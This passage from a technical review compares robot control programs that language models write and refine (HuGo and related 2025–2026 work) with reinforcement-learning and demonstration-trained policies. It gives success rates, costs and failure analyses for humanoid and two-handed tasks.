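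The prompt describes the task, the robot, the observations and the commands, and contains no example program. The code can store information between steps, for instance whether the robot is approaching a button, lining up with it or pressing it. Refinement then proceeds in four steps:

1. The program runs from 100 random starting positions, which gives a success rate. The system picks the first failed attempt.
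2. GPT-5.4 writes a small analysis program for that recording. It summarises the numbers in at most 200 words and selects important video frames, and evenly spaced frames make up the rest of a set of ten.
3. GPT-5.4 diagnoses the attempt from the summary and the frames, then changes part of the code.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if its success rate is higher.

The process stops at 100% success, after three failed changes in a row, or after seven improvements. Choi and colleagues run the process ten times from scratch, keep the best program and test it on 100 new starting positions.

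In a separate test that started from programs with almost no success, refinement reached an average success rate of 53% with video frames and 30% with numbers alone.

The table shows success rates in percent. The first three result columns use a movement network that Choi and colleagues trained, and the last uses NVIDIA's SONIC network.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | HuGo, first drafts | HuGo, refined | HuGo, refined, with SONIC |
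|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck through low gates | 11 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Turn sideways through narrow gates | 0 | 67 | 96 | 98 |
| Push a button | 7 | 74 | 80 | 86 |
| Push a box to a target | 2 | 49 | 89 | 62 |
| Lift a box | 0 | 45 | 76 | 25 |

The reinforcement learning baseline is PPO, trained for 384 million steps to output the same ten commands, with a hand-designed reward for each task. The task requires the box to stay on the target for a second, which a program can handle with a "hold" phase, but PPO often got the box there and then pushed it off again.

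A learner that gets through low gates only 11% of the time is a weak baseline, though, and its failure may be due more to these rewards than to reinforcement learning in general. HuGo's results also depend on picking the best program. A single refined program succeeded 44% of the time on average, while the best of ten succeeded 79% of the time. HuGo still did far better than the baseline. Producing ten programs took a few hours and about $11 in language model fees, while one training run took over two days.

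The saving in practice is smaller than it looks. Each run can involve up to 22 evaluations of 100 episodes, so ten runs can use 22,000 episodes. According to the paper, an episode lasts thousands of steps. At 2,000 steps per episode, the ten runs would use 44 million steps, about a ninth of PPO's budget.

The comparison with demonstrations uses HDMI, which Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) developed to teach humanoids from ordinary videos of people. HDMI extracts the movements of the person and the object, then uses reinforcement learning (PPO) to train a policy to reproduce both, with most of the reward coming from matching the demonstration. Both methods almost always succeeded at opening a door and walking through it. At carrying a bread box, made light enough for HuGo's movement networks, HDMI succeeded 98% of the time and HuGo 81%. Both tasks start from a fixed position, so they don't show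 whether HDMI would cope with the varied starting positions that HuGo's programs handle elsewhere.

### Where the movement network came from

HuGo skips reinforcement learning for each new task, but it still depends on earlier training. Choi and colleagues trained their own movement network with reinforcement learning and a dense reward for following the ten commands. In *SONIC*, a much larger project, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 42 million parameters to reproduce 700 hours of recorded human movement, using 128 graphics processors for a week.

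That training solved the joint-level problem that PromptPO failed to solve and on which Code to Control's humanoid made no progress. It also relied on a very large set of human demonstrations. HuGo's cost of $11 per task excludes the cost of this training, which is fair if the robot already has such a network, since many tasks can share it. Otherwise, someone has to train one first.

### What a trained learner could still add

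HuGo's programs are weakest in its tests of contact with objects. Neither movement network can press hard enough to keep hold of a box, so the box slips during lifting, and a program that only commands hand positions can't directly control grip force. HDMI, by contrast, rewards the learner for pressing hard enough at the right points.

A second failure comes from the language model. With SONIC, the hands hit the box while reaching for it and pushed it off its stand. GPT-5.4 detected the fall but did not identify the path of the arms as the cause. A short hint about the geometry raised success from 25% to 72%, so the ten commands were sufficient and the error was in the model's diagnosis.

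In *PyRUA-Dex*, Ruan, Lv and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded 60.6% of the time across 26 two-handed tasks, compared with 58.6% for the best policy trained on human demonstrations. The trained policy was ahead on undisturbed scenes but lost its lead when objects moved or the lighting changed. Trained policies still did better on 11 tasks, and the programs almost never succeeded on three of these, including pouring from one hand to the other. Ruan and colleagues suggest letting learned controllers take over during contact. *FORCA* (2026) instead has an agent revise its programs using force measurements from the real robot.

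Code to Control gives its programs a prepared list of objects, and HuGo gives its programs exact positions, which a motion-capture system supplies on the real robot. Neither tests programs on raw observations. Preparing these inputs takes work in each new setting, whereas a neural network can learn directly from images.

A program can also work from images. In *Pixel Code Policy* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes programs that find edges, colours and shapes in camera images without a neural network. On 15 real-robot tasks, the programs succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for π0.5, a large neural policy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. However, the agent needed 50 expert demonstrations of each task to write its program. When the task was inserting a small pin, success rose from 0% with one demonstration to 50% with ten and 95% with fifty.

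In Code to Control, the programs chose an action in 11 microseconds, compared with 77 microseconds for PPO's network and 1.3 seconds for asking a language model at every step. A trained network therefore has no speed advantage over a simple program. HuGo, however, relies on a frozen network for the fast reactions that keep the robot upright, and neither paper has a program that makes a humanoid walk without a trained network.

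Programs also have an advantage when a robot behaves differently from its simulation. Two of HuGo's button programs succeeded 90% of the time in simulation, but on the real robot one reached 93% and the other 20%. GPT-5.4 used recordings of the real robot to refine the worse program, which reached 90% after four rounds of ten attempts. The hand had been stopping a few centimetres short, so the main fix was to aim slightly past the button's surface. Retraining a policy would probably take far more than 40 attempts.

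A program can also give the learner a better start instead of replacing it. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had language models write the 253 weights of a small steering network directly, using only 25 simulated test runs. These controllers steered a real tractor. Training the same network by gradient descent gave higher accuracy but took far more simulation, and the language models' designs were a good starting point for that training.

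Choi and colleagues similarly suggest using HuGo's programs to fill a learner's replay buffer or to train a policy that works from camera images, but they tried neither. Lifting a box would be a hard test of the first idea, because a learner that outputs the same ten commands would have the same weak grip. To hold the box, it would also have to adjust the movement network.
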